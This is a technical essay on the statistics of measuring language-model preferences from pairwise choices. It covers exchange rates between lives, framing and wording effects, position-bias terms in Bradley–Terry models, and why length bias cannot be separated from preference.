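The numerator is the utility gap between the groups when the numbers are equal. The slope in the denominator measures how strongly the number of lives affects the model's choices. A rate of ten to one can therefore have two very different explanations. With a slope of 1, the gap is 2.3, and under a Bradley–Terry model GPT-4o would choose one Japanese life over one American life 91% of the time. With a slope of 0.1, the gap is 0.23, and it would choose the Japanese life only 56% of the time. In the second case, nationality has little effect on its choices, but so does the number of lives. It would choose to save 1,000 people over one person from the same country only 67% of the time.

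Framing effects change exchange rates through the same formula. Suppose a new wording raises one country's curve by 0.25. That country's exchange rate against the others rises by a factor of 1.3 if the slope is 1, by 2.7 if the slope is 0.25, and by 12 if the slope is 0.1. A shift of the same size in ten of 500 outcomes left the correlation above 0.999, so a high correlation between wordings doesn't show that exchange rates are stable. If the slopes differ between groups, the exchange rate also depends on the number of lives at which researchers calculate it.

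Trhlik and colleagues measured instability in exchange rates directly, using a simpler definition. They set the utility of "no change" to zero in each of the five contexts and divided one outcome's fitted mean by another's. The largest of the five ratios was 2.47 times the smallest for the median pair of outcomes, and 1.84 times the smallest for human lives compared with $1 million.

Part of that spread may come from the definition. If two outcomes have utilities of 4 and 2, their ratio is 2. If a different context raises "no change" by 1 relative to both, the utilities become 3 and 1 and the ratio becomes 3, although the gap between the outcomes is the same. Ratios also become very large when the denominator is close to zero, which probably explains why the factor exceeded 150 for Mistral Small 4's most extreme 5% of pairs.

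Taking the largest and smallest of five estimates also adds to the spread. With sampling noise of about 20% in each ratio, the largest would typically be 1.6 times the smallest even if context had no effect. A factor of 2.47 is probably more than noise, but the effect of context is smaller than that factor suggests.

Some estimates in the hotel study broke down in the same way. When Reusens and colleagues told Gemini that the user was on a business trip and that the company would pay for everything, its estimated value for club access rose to HK$92,562, about 29 times the price of the most expensive room. Price had almost stopped affecting the choices, so the willingness-to-pay formula divided by a number close to zero. When they added three examples of the user choosing expensive rooms, Gemini appeared to favour higher prices, and every willingness-to-pay estimate was negative.

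When the user was instead a student on a tight budget, Gemini always chose the cheaper room. The fit then had no finite solution, because a more extreme price coefficient always improved it. The fit failed for the smaller models for a different reason. Llama 3.2 3B, for example, always chose the first room, so its answers contained no information about any feature.

These failures are easy to recognise because hotel prices are familiar, and nobody would believe that club access is worth HK$92,562 a night. Readers have no similar way to check a rate of ten American lives to one Japanese life, and they can't tell from the number whether it reflects a strong preference or a small denominator.

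### News or a trade-off

The exchange rates also depend on how GPT-4o interprets the question. The prompt asks which of two observations about the world it prefers, but the published conclusion that GPT-4o would trade ten lives for one depends on reading the answer as a decision about whom to save.

Soon after the study appeared, the reader who had tested the names for the model argued online that these are different questions. One option might say that someone in Nigeria has survived malaria, and the other that someone in the United States has. The first is clearly good news, but the second also implies that someone caught malaria in a country where it is rare, perhaps because of an outbreak. A person who values both lives equally could therefore still prefer the news from Nigeria.

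The reader then reran the experiments with a prompt that stated what would happen to both groups under each option. The earlier options were "600 Christians are saved" and "500 Muslims are saved". With the new prompt, GPT-4o chose between saving the Christians while the Muslims died and saving the Muslims while the Christians died.

| Exchange rate for GPT-4o | Published | Rerun with original wording | Rerun with both fates stated |
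|---|---|---|---|
| American lives per Japanese life | About 10 | 6.2 | 1.7 |
| Christian lives per atheist life | About 10 | 5.9 | 1.4 |

The order of the groups didn't change, but most of the difference between them disappeared. If a death were the reverse of a rescue, stating both fates would double the utility gap between the options but leave the exchange rate unchanged. The new wording must have changed either how GPT-4o interpreted the question or which factors affected its answers.

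The study's first author replied that the prompts were meant as questions about news, with the model evaluating the state of the world that each observation implied, relative to an assumed baseline. Making the options mutually exclusive would imply different states, so he didn't expect identical utilities. He also pointed out that the experiment concerned terminal illness, which kills people in every country, so the malaria example didn't apply. The researchers had tried adding "who would otherwise die" to rule out an effect of national healthcare quality, and he said the magnitudes were robust to that change.

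His point about malaria is fair, and the results for religion support it. News that a Christian has recovered from a terminal illness has no obvious bad implications for the rest of the world, yet that exchange rate fell just as sharply. Something other than background news must explain much of the change. Perhaps stating that the other group will die makes it harder to ignore that the two groups have equal worth.

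But the reply doesn't justify the published wording. If the prompt asks about news, the rates don't show how many lives GPT-4o would sacrifice. If it asks about a trade-off, the version that spells out the trade-off tests it more directly, and gives a rate much closer to one.

The rerun is one reader's unpublished experiment, and some of its raw answers were hard to reproduce. With the original wording, GPT-4o mini chose $30 for itself over saving a Muslim's life 68% of the time when the money was option B, but almost never when the order was reversed. When the first author asked the model the same question, it chose the life more than 95% of the time. On further attempts, the reader's results varied from about 60–40 in favour of the money to about 90–10 in favour of the life. When the question stated both fates, the model chose the life more than 99.9% of the time in each order. Changing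 the wording can therefore change the order effect as well as the apparent preference.

In the same discussion, the first author also conceded that the models have no single utility function. He said that letting them reason before answering brought the exchange rates "much closer to 1", and he compared the two sets of values to fast and slow thinking in people. On this account, the ten-to-one rate describes the answers GPT-4o gives without reasoning. But context still matters when models reason. In Trhlik and colleagues' experiments, the models reasoned in every context, and their utilities still differed between contexts.

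### Artifacts and different questions

Two prompts are equivalent if a person with fixed preferences who understood both would have to answer them alike. Any systematic difference between a model's answers to equivalent prompts is an artifact. If such a person could reasonably answer the two prompts differently, a difference in the model's answers is not evidence that its preferences are unstable.

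| Change to the prompt | Same question? | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Letters or colours as labels, spacing, punctuation | Yes | Average, and report the spread |
| Paraphrase or translation | Yes, if the meaning survives | Average, and report the spread |
| Longer description of one option | Only if it adds no information | Compare with a short version of the same content |
| Stating what happens to the other group | No, if the original asks about news | Fit separately |
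| Describing the user as a student or business traveller | No | Fit separately |
| Making the choice part of a script or article | Usually not for matters of taste, but yes for facts | Fit separately, with factual questions as a control |
| Reasoning before the answer | Yes | Report both results |

In the writing tasks, a video script is written in the user's voice, so a model may choose what a video blogger would be likely to say. Trhlik and colleagues acknowledge that they can't distinguish such guesses about the user from changes in the model's own preferences. The guess would explain a different opinion about which country has better vibes, but not a different ranking by life expectancy.

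A model may choose differently when it reasons first, even though the question is the same. Neither answer is obviously wrong, since a person may also change their mind after thinking. Which answer matters depends on whether the model will reason when someone relies on its choice.

The classification can depend on how the model understands the text as well as on the text itself, as the recipient called "you" shows. If GPT-4o mini takes "you" to mean itself, the longer name adds nothing and the drop in value is an artifact. If it takes "you" to mean a human reader, the two names refer to different recipients. Asking the model who "you" refers to would be a simple first check, though its answer may not match how it interprets the word when making choices.

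Averaging results across versions of a prompt is reasonable when the differences between them are artifacts, provided the researchers say which versions they averaged. When the versions pose different questions, the average isn't an answer to either one. For example, the geometric mean of the two rerun rates for American and Japanese lives is about 3.2, which describes neither how GPT-4o ranks the news nor whom it would save.

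## Estimating a position term alongside the utilities

Averaging over both orders leaves the position effect in the data, where it compresses the utility gaps. A researcher who keeps the orders separate can estimate the effect as a parameter and remove it. The simplest model for this is the one behind the earlier examples, which adds a constant κ to the Bradley–Terry log-odds:

log( P(first chosen) / P(second chosen) ) = U(first) − U(second) + κ

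*DIAL* credits this extension to a 1977 paper by the statisticians Davidson and Beaver. If an option's strength is the exponential of its utility, listing it first multiplies that strength by exp(κ), which is about 7.4 when κ is 2.

Ordinary logistic regression software can fit the model. Each answer becomes a row of data, with +1 in the column of the outcome that came first, −1 in the column of the one that came second and 0 in all the others. The regression predicts whether the first outcome won, and its intercept is κ. Estimating κ requires data that record which outcome came first, while a plain Bradley–Terry fit needs only the winner and loser of each comparison.

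### From two choice rates to a gap and a position term

In the earlier example with a true gap of 1 and κ = 2, the language model picks x 95.3% of the time when x comes first and 26.9% when it comes second. The log-odds of choosing x are

x first: log(0.953 / 0.047) = 3

x second: log(0.269 / 0.731) = −1

The model sets these equal to Δ + κ and Δ − κ, so the gap Δ is half their sum, (3 − 1)/2 = 1, and the position term κ is half their difference, (3 + 1)/2 = 2. Buchanan and Foster made the same calculation with logits. Taking half the sum also averages over the two orders, but on the log-odds scale. Averaging the rates instead gives 61.1%, which corresponds to a gap of only 0.45.

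The calculation often fails with sampled answers. If a researcher collects ten answers in each order, there is a 62% chance that x wins all ten when it comes first. The observed rate is then 100% and its log-odds are infinite. A common fix adds half an answer to each count, which turns 10–0 into 10.5–0.5 and gives log-odds of 3.04. But a 10–0 count gives this same estimate whether the true value is 3 or 10, and no estimate from ten answers can be higher.

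Fitting all pairs together avoids most of this trouble, because the pairs share one κ and each outcome appears in many of them. A unanimous pair then only requires Δ + κ to be large, and the other comparisons determine how large.

Joint fitting also changes how a position lock affects the estimated utilities. Suppose other pairs show that κ is 6, and the language model answers "A" all 20 times for x and y. With the position term, those 20 answers have a probability of 95% if the utility gap is 0, 93% if it is 1 and 83% if it is 2. The lock is therefore weak evidence about the gap, and the estimate comes mainly from comparisons of x and y with other outcomes. Without a position term, the same answers are 11 times as probable under a gap of 0 as under a gap of 1, so the fit moves the utilities of x and y closer together. The estimated gap is the same if the language model answers "A" because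 it is undecided, provided it always uses the same slot.

Infinite estimates can still occur if one outcome wins or loses every comparison, as an asteroid strike might. In *OSCAR*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) guarantee finite estimates by adding a ridge penalty, which slightly penalizes large parameter values. They caution that the penalty cannot supply missing information. If two sets of parameters make identical predictions, the choice between them depends on the penalty alone.

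### Which comparisons identify κ

Some designs make that failure unavoidable. If every question in a study puts a sum of money first and an object second, raising κ by 1 and lowering the utility of every sum by 1 leaves all the predictions unchanged, so the data cannot separate a habit of choosing the first option from a preference for money.

*DIAL* gives the general condition. The comparisons must connect all the outcomes, and they must contain at least one loop around which the position terms don't cancel. A pair in both orders is the shortest such loop. Three outcomes also suffice, even if each pair appears only once. With x listed before y, y before z and z before x, the three log-odds for the first option are

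Δ(x,y) + κ, Δ(y,z) + κ and Δ(z,x) + κ

The gaps sum to zero around the loop, so the total is 3κ. Other arrangements of the three pairs give κ, −κ or −3κ, so the position term never cancels. A study that asks about each pair once can therefore estimate a constant position term, as long as its comparisons include loops of this kind.

### The Thurstonian version

For the model that Mazeika and colleagues fit, the position term goes into the numerator:

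P(x chosen, x first) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y) + κ) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

P(x chosen, x second) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y) − κ) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

The calculation now uses the inverse of Φ instead of the log-odds. If the denominator is 2, the gap is 1 and κ is 2, the two rates are 93.3% and 30.9%, which correspond to 1.5 and −0.5 on the normal scale. Half their sum gives 0.5 for the gap, and half their difference gives 1 for the position term. Both estimates are half the true values because the calculation returns each quantity divided by the denominator.

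If κ is the same for every pair, the half-difference is small where the variances are large, so the order effect directly measures the noise in each comparison. If κ varies, some of that variation will show up in the fitted variances.

The position term could also go outside the fraction. Inside, it represents a fixed amount of utility that an option gains by coming first, while outside it represents a response habit that is equally strong however noisy the comparison is. The two versions are equivalent when all variances are equal. When variances differ, the versions can be compared by their accuracy on held-out presentations.

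### Evidence that one constant is too simple

Estimates of κ differ between language models, but this isn't a problem in preference studies because researchers usually fit each model separately. Variation within one model is harder to handle. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) provides good evidence on this. It re-analyses experiments by Laurito and colleagues on "AI–AI bias", the tendency of language models to prefer descriptions written by other language models over those written by people. The re-analysis covers 27 runs that recorded which slot won. In each run, one model chose between human and model-written descriptions of products, papers or films, with every pair shown in both orders.

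A model with no position effect would choose the first description half the time. The actual rates ranged from 10.9% (GPT-3.5 judging GPT-4's film summaries) to 92.3% (Llama 3.1 70B judging Mixtral's product descriptions). The share of items on which the model chose the same position in both orders ranged from 8% to 84%, with a median of 40%.

Unless the judge's answers were close to deterministic, these shares somewhat overstate the position effect, because each order produced only one answer per item. An unbiased judge that prefers one text 80% of the time would choose the same slot twice on 32% of items by chance. Chance cannot explain the 84% or first-slot rates so far from a half.

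A separate constant for each model would still miss much of the variation. Llama 3.1 70B chose by position on 72% of the product descriptions it had written and on 26% of those written by other models. GPT-3.5 judged the same GPT-4 film summaries twice on one day, choosing the first summary 11% of the time in one run and 49% in the other. The runs date from January 2025 and the models are old, so these figures may not apply to current systems. But κ differed greatly for the same model on the same task, and a careful study of any system would have to check for such variation.

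Denney and DiGiuseppe (2026), in *JEV versus LLMs*, report a milder case. JEV is a commercial model that returns a probability for each permitted answer and writes no text. In one study, it judged which of two survey responses showed more knowledge of interest rates, with an average bias of 3.6 percentage points toward the second slot. The average bias was 0.3 points toward the first slot in the other study, where JEV judged which of two predictions about the US debt ceiling expressed more uncertainty.

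The change of direction is weak evidence by itself, since 0.3 points is close to zero, but the flip rates are more informative. Swapping the two texts changed the winner in 8.8% of pairs in the interest-rate study and 8.5% in the debt-ceiling study, whereas repeating an identical request changed it 1.4% of the time. Most of the flips in the debt-ceiling study must therefore be order effects. Some favor the first slot and others the second, so they cancel in the average, and a single κ near zero would miss nearly all of them.

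Yet the scores that Denney and DiGiuseppe fitted separately to the two orders correlated at 0.982. Each survey response was compared with twenty others chosen at random, and position effects that differ in direction between opponents tend to cancel over twenty comparisons. Order also hardly affects pairs with a clear preference, and those pairs determine most of the ranking. Like the correlations between wordings, this figure supports the overall ranking but is much weaker evidence about the gap between any two close items.

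### Letting the position term vary

The first extension is a separate κ for each group of questions, such as one for comparisons of money and one for comparisons of lives. If the groups are small, one can model their position terms as draws from a normal distribution and estimate its mean and variance. The estimates of κ for groups with few answers then stay close to that mean.

Another version lets κ depend on how close the options are. Denney and DiGiuseppe's data suggest that it should. When JEV gave its choice a probability between 0.50 and 0.70, the bias toward the second slot averaged 7.2 percentage points. Between 0.85 and 0.95, it averaged 0.8 points. A constant κ would also produce a smaller shift on clear pairs, because a given change in log-odds moves a rate less when the rate is near 0 or 1. That accounts for a reduction by a factor of about 2.7, whereas the observed factor is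 9. So κ itself seems to shrink as the gap grows, although opposite effects on different pairs may also cancel in these averages. A simple formula for this is

κ(x,y) = κ₀ · exp( −|Δ| / c )

Here κ₀ is the position term at an exact tie, and c controls how fast it fades. The term depends only on the size of the gap, so it is the same in both orders, and half the sum of the log-odds still equals Δ.

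At the extreme, every pair has its own κ. Each pair must then be asked in both orders, and the utilities depend on the data only through the half-sums. This protects the utilities from any variation in κ between pairs but makes the estimates noisier.

If the question offers "equal" as an answer, the model also needs a tie parameter. In the version that Davidson proposed in 1970, with a position term added, the three answers have probabilities proportional to

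first: exp( U(first) + κ/2 )

second: exp( U(second) − κ/2 )

equal: ν · exp( (U(first) + U(second)) / 2 )

Ties are most likely when the utilities are close, and ν controls how common they are. For any ν, the log-odds of "first" over "second" are still the utility gap plus κ. Forced-choice answers contain no information about ν because they don't allow ties.

In the data that Liu and colleagues analysed, ties mattered much less than position. Adding a tie parameter to a fit that already included position improved log loss on held-out questions by at most 0.008 on four datasets. Adding position to a fit without it improved log loss by 0.084 to 0.141.

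### A separate utility for each slot

In the online discussion of *Utility Engineering*, the reader who reran the comparisons of lives suggested a more flexible model that treats "ten Americans saved, shown as option A" and "ten Americans saved, shown as option B" as different outcomes, each with its own utility. Researchers could then calculate an exchange rate between the positions, as they do between countries.

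If the position term is a constant κ and the utility of saving N people is a ln N + b, listing an option first has the same effect as multiplying N by exp(κ/a). For κ = 0.5, this factor is 1.6 when the slope a is 1 and 7.4 when a is 0.25, so a position effect that looks small in logits can be equivalent to saving several times as many people.

The reader also noticed that the favoured slot might differ between questions, and considered replacing "option A" with "whichever slot the model favours on this question". But the same answers would then both identify the favoured slot and measure its advantage, so even a respondent who tossed a coin would seem to favour a slot. In twenty tosses, the more frequent letter comes up about 59% of the time on average, which corresponds to a κ of 0.36. The reader was unsure about the whole idea and found the argument that locks express neutrality persuasive.

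The original version, with fixed slots, is well defined. Let f(x) be the utility of x in the first slot and s(x) its utility in the second. The log-odds of choosing x over y are f(x) − s(y) when x comes first and s(x) − f(y) when y comes first. Adding the same number to every f and every s leaves these log-odds unchanged, so the choices can determine the utilities only up to one common constant.

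They determine everything else if the comparisons link all the utilities together. Showing a single pair in both orders doesn't link them, because f(x) is compared only with s(y), and f(y) only with s(x). Three outcomes are enough if every pair is shown in both orders. Two first-slot utilities are never compared directly, but both are compared with the third outcome's second-slot utility.

Half the sum of the log-odds is now the difference between two midpoints:

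(f(x) + s(x))/2 − (f(y) + s(y))/2

Half the difference is the average of the two outcomes' slot advantages, f(x) − s(x) and f(y) − s(y). The model therefore lets κ vary between pairs, but only according to which outcomes they contain. The earlier example of unequal weighting, with factors of 1.2 and 0.8, fits this pattern. In that example, better options gain more from coming first, and the midpoints equal the original utilities.

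It is tempting to call the midpoint the preference that the language model would have without a position effect, but the data don't require this. Consider two outcomes with these utilities:

| | First slot | Second slot | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 3.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| y | 1.8 | 1.6 | 1.7 |

The midpoints favour x by 0.3 and the first-slot utilities favour it by 1.2, but the second-slot utilities favour y by 0.6. If the language model evaluates the first option properly and neglects the second, the first-slot utilities are the better measure. If it gives the first option an unearned bonus that grows with how striking the text is, the second-slot utilities may be better. Using the midpoint assumes that the two slots distort utility by equal and opposite amounts. Collecting more answers would make all six numbers more precise but would not show which column to use.

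When the slot advantage is the same for every outcome, all three columns give the same gaps, so the choice of convention doesn't matter in practice. Researchers can check this by fitting the slot-specific model. If the advantages f(x) − s(x) vary by no more than sampling error, a single κ is adequate. If they vary a lot, any ranking that changes between columns depends on the convention.

### Results from language-model judges

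Most work on position terms concerns language models that judge which of two texts is better. Liu and colleagues give each judge a sensitivity γ, which measures how strongly differences in quality affect its choices, along with its own position term:

log-odds of the first text = γ · (quality of first − quality of second) + κ

Their full model also includes terms for text length and for whether the judge belongs to the same family as the model that wrote the texts. They show that leaving out κ lowers the estimated sensitivity even when both orders are equally common. Close to a tie, the omission multiplies the estimate by 1 − D², where D is the rate at which the judge picks the first of two equally good texts minus the rate at which it picks the second. A judge that picks the first 90% of the time has a D of 0.8, so its estimated sensitivity is 36% of the true value. This is the compression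 described earlier, and here it makes the judge look less reliable than it is.

They tested the prediction on real judges, using 594 questions to estimate each judge's position term and 198 others to estimate the judge's sensitivity with and without that term. For the 15 judges with usable estimates, the logarithms of the observed and predicted ratios of the two sensitivities had a correlation of 0.99. Llama-4-Scout's sensitivity, for example, rose from 0.36 to 0.67 once the fit included position. Because the two steps used separate questions, this is stronger evidence than a good fit to one dataset, although both steps use the same logistic model.

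A position term cannot recover information about preferences that the judgments don't contain. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B chose the first text in more than 99% of judgments when the researchers tested both orders, and its estimated sensitivity was still zero with a position term included.

Across four datasets, adding a position term to the model reduced log loss on held-out questions by 14–23%. Some of that gain is expected, because the term helps the model predict answers that depend on position. The rankings are a more demanding test. On MT-Bench, a benchmark of chatbot conversations, the fit with the position term ranked all six candidates in the same order as human votes. The fit without it differed only in the top two, ranking claude-v1 first and GPT-4 second, so the improvement in ranking comes from a single pair.

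*DIAL* examines what happens when one order is more common than the other. It uses over 410,000 judgments by 21 language models, with each comparison presented in both orders. In one test, the researchers swapped the order in only 5% of the comparisons. In another, they also added eight artificial judges that responded only to position. Fits that ignored order became much worse at predicting human votes, while those with a position term for each judge remained stable.

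The third study, *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (Katoch, Selby and colleagues, 2026), combines pairwise choices with numerical ratings of single answers. On MT-Bench, it reports an estimated position term of −0.165, which favours the second slot. The printed 95% confidence interval of −0.253 to +0.076 includes zero, but the plus sign is probably a misprint, because an interval ending at −0.076 would be centred on the estimate. The standard deviation of the position term across judges was 0.337, about twice the size of the average, so some judges probably favour the first slot.

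Some candidates appeared first far more often than others, so even a modest position effect could distort their scores. The corrected and uncorrected rankings had a Kendall correlation of 0.80, so they disagree on about one pair in ten. The correction covers position, length and model family together, and Katoch and colleagues don't report how much of the disagreement is due to position.

They also claim that the corrected model needs fewer comparisons. In simulations with 30 candidates, it recovered the true ranking from less data than simple win rates or average scores did. Those are weak baselines, particularly when candidates face opponents of unequal strength. A plain Bradley–Terry fit to balanced data would have better tested what the bias terms contribute.

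### What carries over to preferences

The algebra carries over because neither the choice rates nor the formulas depend on whether U stands for quality or value. The sensitivity result matters when comparing preferences across language models. If two models have identical utilities but one has κ = 0 and the other κ = 2, averaging shrinks the second model's gaps near a tie to 42% of their size, which makes all its preferences appear weaker.

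The sizes of the estimates are less likely to carry over, because a judge compares two long texts, whereas a typical outcome in *Utility Engineering* is one sentence. Position effects that come from reading the second text after several hundred words of the first may be weaker or absent in short questions.

Preference studies also lack an outside standard like the human votes that Liu and colleagues used. Researchers can show that a position term improves predictions of individual answers and makes the utilities agree more closely between prompts, but neither result proves that the remaining gap is a preference.

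*DIAL* pools information across judges by assuming that they partly share one ranking of the candidates. This assumption is reasonable when judges compare the quality of chatbots, and it helps estimate the scores for a judge that has made few comparisons. In a study of whether language models have the same values, it would presuppose part of what the study is meant to test.

Liu and colleagues also group judgments of the same prompt when they calculate confidence intervals, because errors in those judgments tend to be correlated. In their simulations, intervals that ignored the grouping contained the true value only 83–84% of the time instead of 95%. In preference data, the natural group is the pair. Twenty answers about one pair are all affected by that pair's wording, so they provide less information about the utilities than one answer about each of twenty pairs.

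### Averaging compared with explicit estimation

Asking about each pair in both orders takes twice as many prompts as asking in one. In *Efficient LLM Comparative Assessment*, Liusie, Fathullah and colleagues (2024) consider this a poor use of calls and correct for position with a single number, which they estimate from the average probability that the language model gives to the first text. Over random pairs in random order, the first and second texts are equally good on average, so any departure from 50% should come from position. For the Bradley–Terry model, the estimated position effect is the log-odds of that average probability.

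The shortcut is easy to compute but underestimates κ when the utility gaps are large. Suppose κ is 2, and the first option is better by 3 in half of the comparisons and worse by 3 in the rest. The model picks the first option 99.3% of the time in the first half and 26.9% in the second, an average of 63.1%. The log-odds of that average are only 0.54, far below the true κ of 2. Fitting κ together with the utilities uses the same answers and avoids this underestimate.

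When a study has asked each question in both orders, pooling the answers loses little information. In the Bradley–Terry model with a constant κ, the estimates depend on the answers only through how many times each outcome won and how many times the first-listed option won. Pooling keeps each outcome's wins and loses only the first-listed count, which is a single total for each language model. Anyone with that total and the list of questions could fit the position term to data that had already been pooled. The error in the usual procedure comes from converting the pooled rates into utility gaps as if κ were zero.

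The correction makes a single estimate more accurate only when there is enough data. For a pair with a gap of 1 and κ = 2, where κ is known from other pairs, the corrected gap has a typical error of about 0.64 with 20 answers. The uncorrected gap varies less from sample to sample but is centred on 0.45, and its typical error is also about 0.64. With 200 answers, the typical error is 0.20 with the correction and 0.56 without it. Each outcome in *Utility Engineering* takes part in roughly 720 answers, so the bias matters more there than the sampling noise. When κ is 0.3, averaging shrinks gaps near a tie by only about 2%, a difference few studies could detect.

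Estimating a separate κ for every pair raises the variance of the estimated gap by about 65% in the same example, because each position term must be estimated from that pair's data alone. The variance does not increase when the two options are tied.

| Design and fit | Prompts per pair | If κ is constant | If κ varies between pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both orders, averaged | 2 | Gaps too small | Gaps too small, by differing amounts |
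| Both orders, one κ | 2 | Unbiased in large samples | Gaps too small where κ is above average, too large where it is below |
| Both orders, one κ per pair | 2 | Unbiased in large samples, but noisier | Unbiased in large samples, but noisier |
| One random order, one κ | 1 | Unbiased in large samples | Variation in κ adds noise to the utilities |

A position effect reduces the information in each answer, and no method of analysis can recover what is lost. Near a tie, an answer from a language model with κ = 2 carries 42% as much information about the gap as it would without a position effect, so a study needs 2.4 times as many answers for the same precision. With κ = 6, it needs about 100 times as many. Changing the prompt to reduce the position effect may then help more than any correction, provided the question stays the same.

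The single-order design needs the fewest queries, but it relies heavily on κ being constant. If κ varies between pairs with a standard deviation of 1, each pair's estimated utility gap is wrong by about 1, however many times the researcher repeats the question. Over 36 comparisons, this leaves an error of roughly 0.17 in an outcome's utility. Asking in both orders removes most of this error, because x's loss from coming second against an opponent offsets its gain from coming first. The researcher can pilot a few hundred pairs in both orders to see how much κ varies before deciding whether one order is enough.

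## Biases that choice data cannot separate from preference

Researchers can estimate a position effect because each outcome appears in both slots. A language model may also favour long descriptions, but an outcome usually has the same description in every question. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (Xu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) shows that the choices then contain no information about how large a length effect to subtract, even if researchers add a term for length to the Bradley–Terry model. The paper studies language models that judge which of two texts is better, but the same algebra applies to outcomes.

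### One set of choices, many sets of utilities

Let L(x) be the length of the description of x, or any other feature that stays fixed, such as how elaborate the description is. When x comes first, the model with both terms is

log( P(x chosen) / P(y chosen) ) = U(x) − U(y) + c · (L(x) − L(y)) + κ

The coefficient c is the number of logits that one unit of length adds. Suppose we add d · L(x) to the utility of every outcome x, for any number d, and lower c by d. The utility gap between x and y rises by d · (L(x) − L(y)) and the length term falls by the same amount, so the log-odds don't change. This is true for every pair in either order, so choosing different pairs or collecting more answers cannot determine c.

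Suppose x, y and z have descriptions of length 0, 1 and 2. After allowing for position, the language model picks y over x 62% of the time, z over y 75% of the time and z over x 83% of the time. Each row of this table predicts exactly those rates:

| Length effect c | U(x) | U(y) | U(z) | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.6 | z, y, x |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | z, then x and y tied |
| 1 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.4 | x, z, y |

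In the first row, length has no effect and z has the highest utility. In the last row, x has the highest utility, and the model chooses z only because z's description is the longest. The choices determine the sum U + cL, which Xu and colleagues call apparent quality and we call apparent utility.

### Why position is different

Swapping x and y reverses both the utility gap and the length gap but leaves the position term κ unchanged, so a change in the utilities can reproduce a length effect but not a position effect. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026) makes the same distinction between static covariates, which are fixed properties of an object, and dynamic ones, such as home advantage or position in a list. The utilities can absorb any static covariate, including length.

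Length can be dynamic, meaning it can vary between comparisons for the same item, when the ranked items are not themselves texts. Katoch and colleagues rank chatbots, and each chatbot writes answers of many lengths, so the data can determine a length coefficient. But if a chatbot's longer answers are also its better ones, the coefficient combines length bias with a preference for quality.

Researchers can check for this problem before collecting any choices. *Inference in a generalized Bradley-Terry model for paired comparisons with covariates* (2025) requires that, once one utility is set to zero, the table of comparisons have as many linearly independent columns as there are parameters left to estimate. For the 30-item pools of Xu and colleagues, the model has 32 parameters (30 utilities, c and κ), but the table has only 30 independent columns. One of the two missing columns is due to the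 arbitrary zero point of utility and is harmless. The other is missing because changes in the utilities can offset a change in the length effect.

### More comparisons of the same kind

Xu and colleagues also measured the problem on real answers. They fixed c at a series of values, refitted all the other parameters each time, and recorded the log-likelihood of the best fit. If the answers contain information about c, the log-likelihood must fall as c moves away from its best value. Log-likelihood is measured in nats, and a fall of 1 nat makes the answers 2.7 times less probable.

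They did this for 48 pools of answers from four open-weight judges, moving c by up to 1 in either direction. The log-likelihood changed by 0.0000 nats in every pool, from the smallest (240 comparisons) to the largest (6,320).

The zeros follow from the proof, so finding them confirms the algebra and isn't a discovery about these judges. Xu and colleagues say this themselves, and add that the theorem would not surprise a psychometrician. They object that people who correct language-model judges for length report the coefficient as if they had estimated it.

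### How a prior fills the gap

Software will still print a value for c if the analyst adds a prior, an assumption about which parameter values are likely before seeing the data. The usual choice is a normal distribution centred on zero for each utility and for c. All the rows in the table above fit the answers equally well, so the prior alone decides between them. If the utilities have a prior variance of 1, c has a prior variance of τ², and the answers have pinned down the apparent utilities φ, the estimate is

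c = Σ (φ − φ̄)(L − L̄) / ( Σ (L − L̄)² + 1/τ² )

where a bar marks an average over outcomes. In the example, the numerator is 1.6 and the sum of squares is 2. A very wide prior on c gives 0.80, which leaves x and z tied and y slightly behind. A narrow prior with τ² = 0.1 gives 0.13, which leaves z well ahead. The answers are the same in both cases, and the analyst has chosen the ranking by choosing τ.

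With the wide prior, the corrected utilities have no correlation with length. Fan, Hou and Yu (2022), in *Uncertainty Quantification of MLE for Entity Ranking with Covariates*, impose this as an explicit constraint, which makes the answer unique. The constraint defines "the part of the score that the feature doesn't explain", but it doesn't show that the explained part is a bias. One of their example features, a basketball team's ability to make three-point shots, is something a ranking of teams should reflect.

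The prior therefore works when quality is unrelated to the feature. Xu and colleagues built a benchmark with this property. Each item is an answer about the Moon made of six true or false statements, and its quality is the number of true statements minus the number of false ones. In about half of the answers, every statement also has an authoritative-sounding clause with no content. The researchers assigned these clauses so that their correlation with quality stayed below 0.12. With Llama 3.1 8B as the judge, the ranking recovered 50% of the five best answers without the length term and 82% with it. A majority vote over both orders did not improve the biased judges' average, which stayed at 0.61.

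In SummEval, a collection of machine-written summaries with human ratings, longer summaries tend to be better. The same correction lowered the recovery rate there from 0.52 to 0.43. On Nectar, a set of ranked chatbot answers, it lowered the rate slightly, from 0.58 to 0.52.

In simulations, the benefit shrank steadily as the correlation between quality and length rose, and it turned into harm at a correlation between 0.22 and 0.60. This correlation was highest when the judge had a strong bias and lowest when the bias was weak or the pool was small. Xu and colleagues warn against using any of these figures as a threshold. Nobody could apply one to preferences, because calculating the correlation requires the true utilities, which are unknown.

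An outcome's value probably correlates positively with the length of its description. "You receive a fully furnished apartment in New York City" is longer than "You receive a kayak" partly because it describes a more valuable gift. Correcting for length would therefore remove some of the model's genuine preference for the apartment from the estimate.

### Two remedies for judges

The first remedy is to write the same content in a terse and an elaborate form and give both forms a single utility. Utility and length can then no longer be traded against each other, because adding d · L would give the two forms different utilities unless d is zero. When the judge compares the two forms of one answer directly, the utilities cancel and the log-odds depend only on c and κ.

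Xu and colleagues ran this test on the same 48 pools. With 8 answers in two forms each, the log-likelihood varied by 10.8 nats over the range of c, so the best value made the data about 50,000 times more probable than the worst. With 40 answers, it varied by 172.7 nats.

This design assumes that the two forms share a utility, although the researchers describe it as restoring the missing information "rather than adding an assumption". The figures of 0.0000 and 172.7 come from the same answers, and the two analyses differ only in whether they make this assumption. It is a safe assumption in the Moon benchmark, because the researchers wrote the extra clauses to be empty and defined quality by counting true statements.

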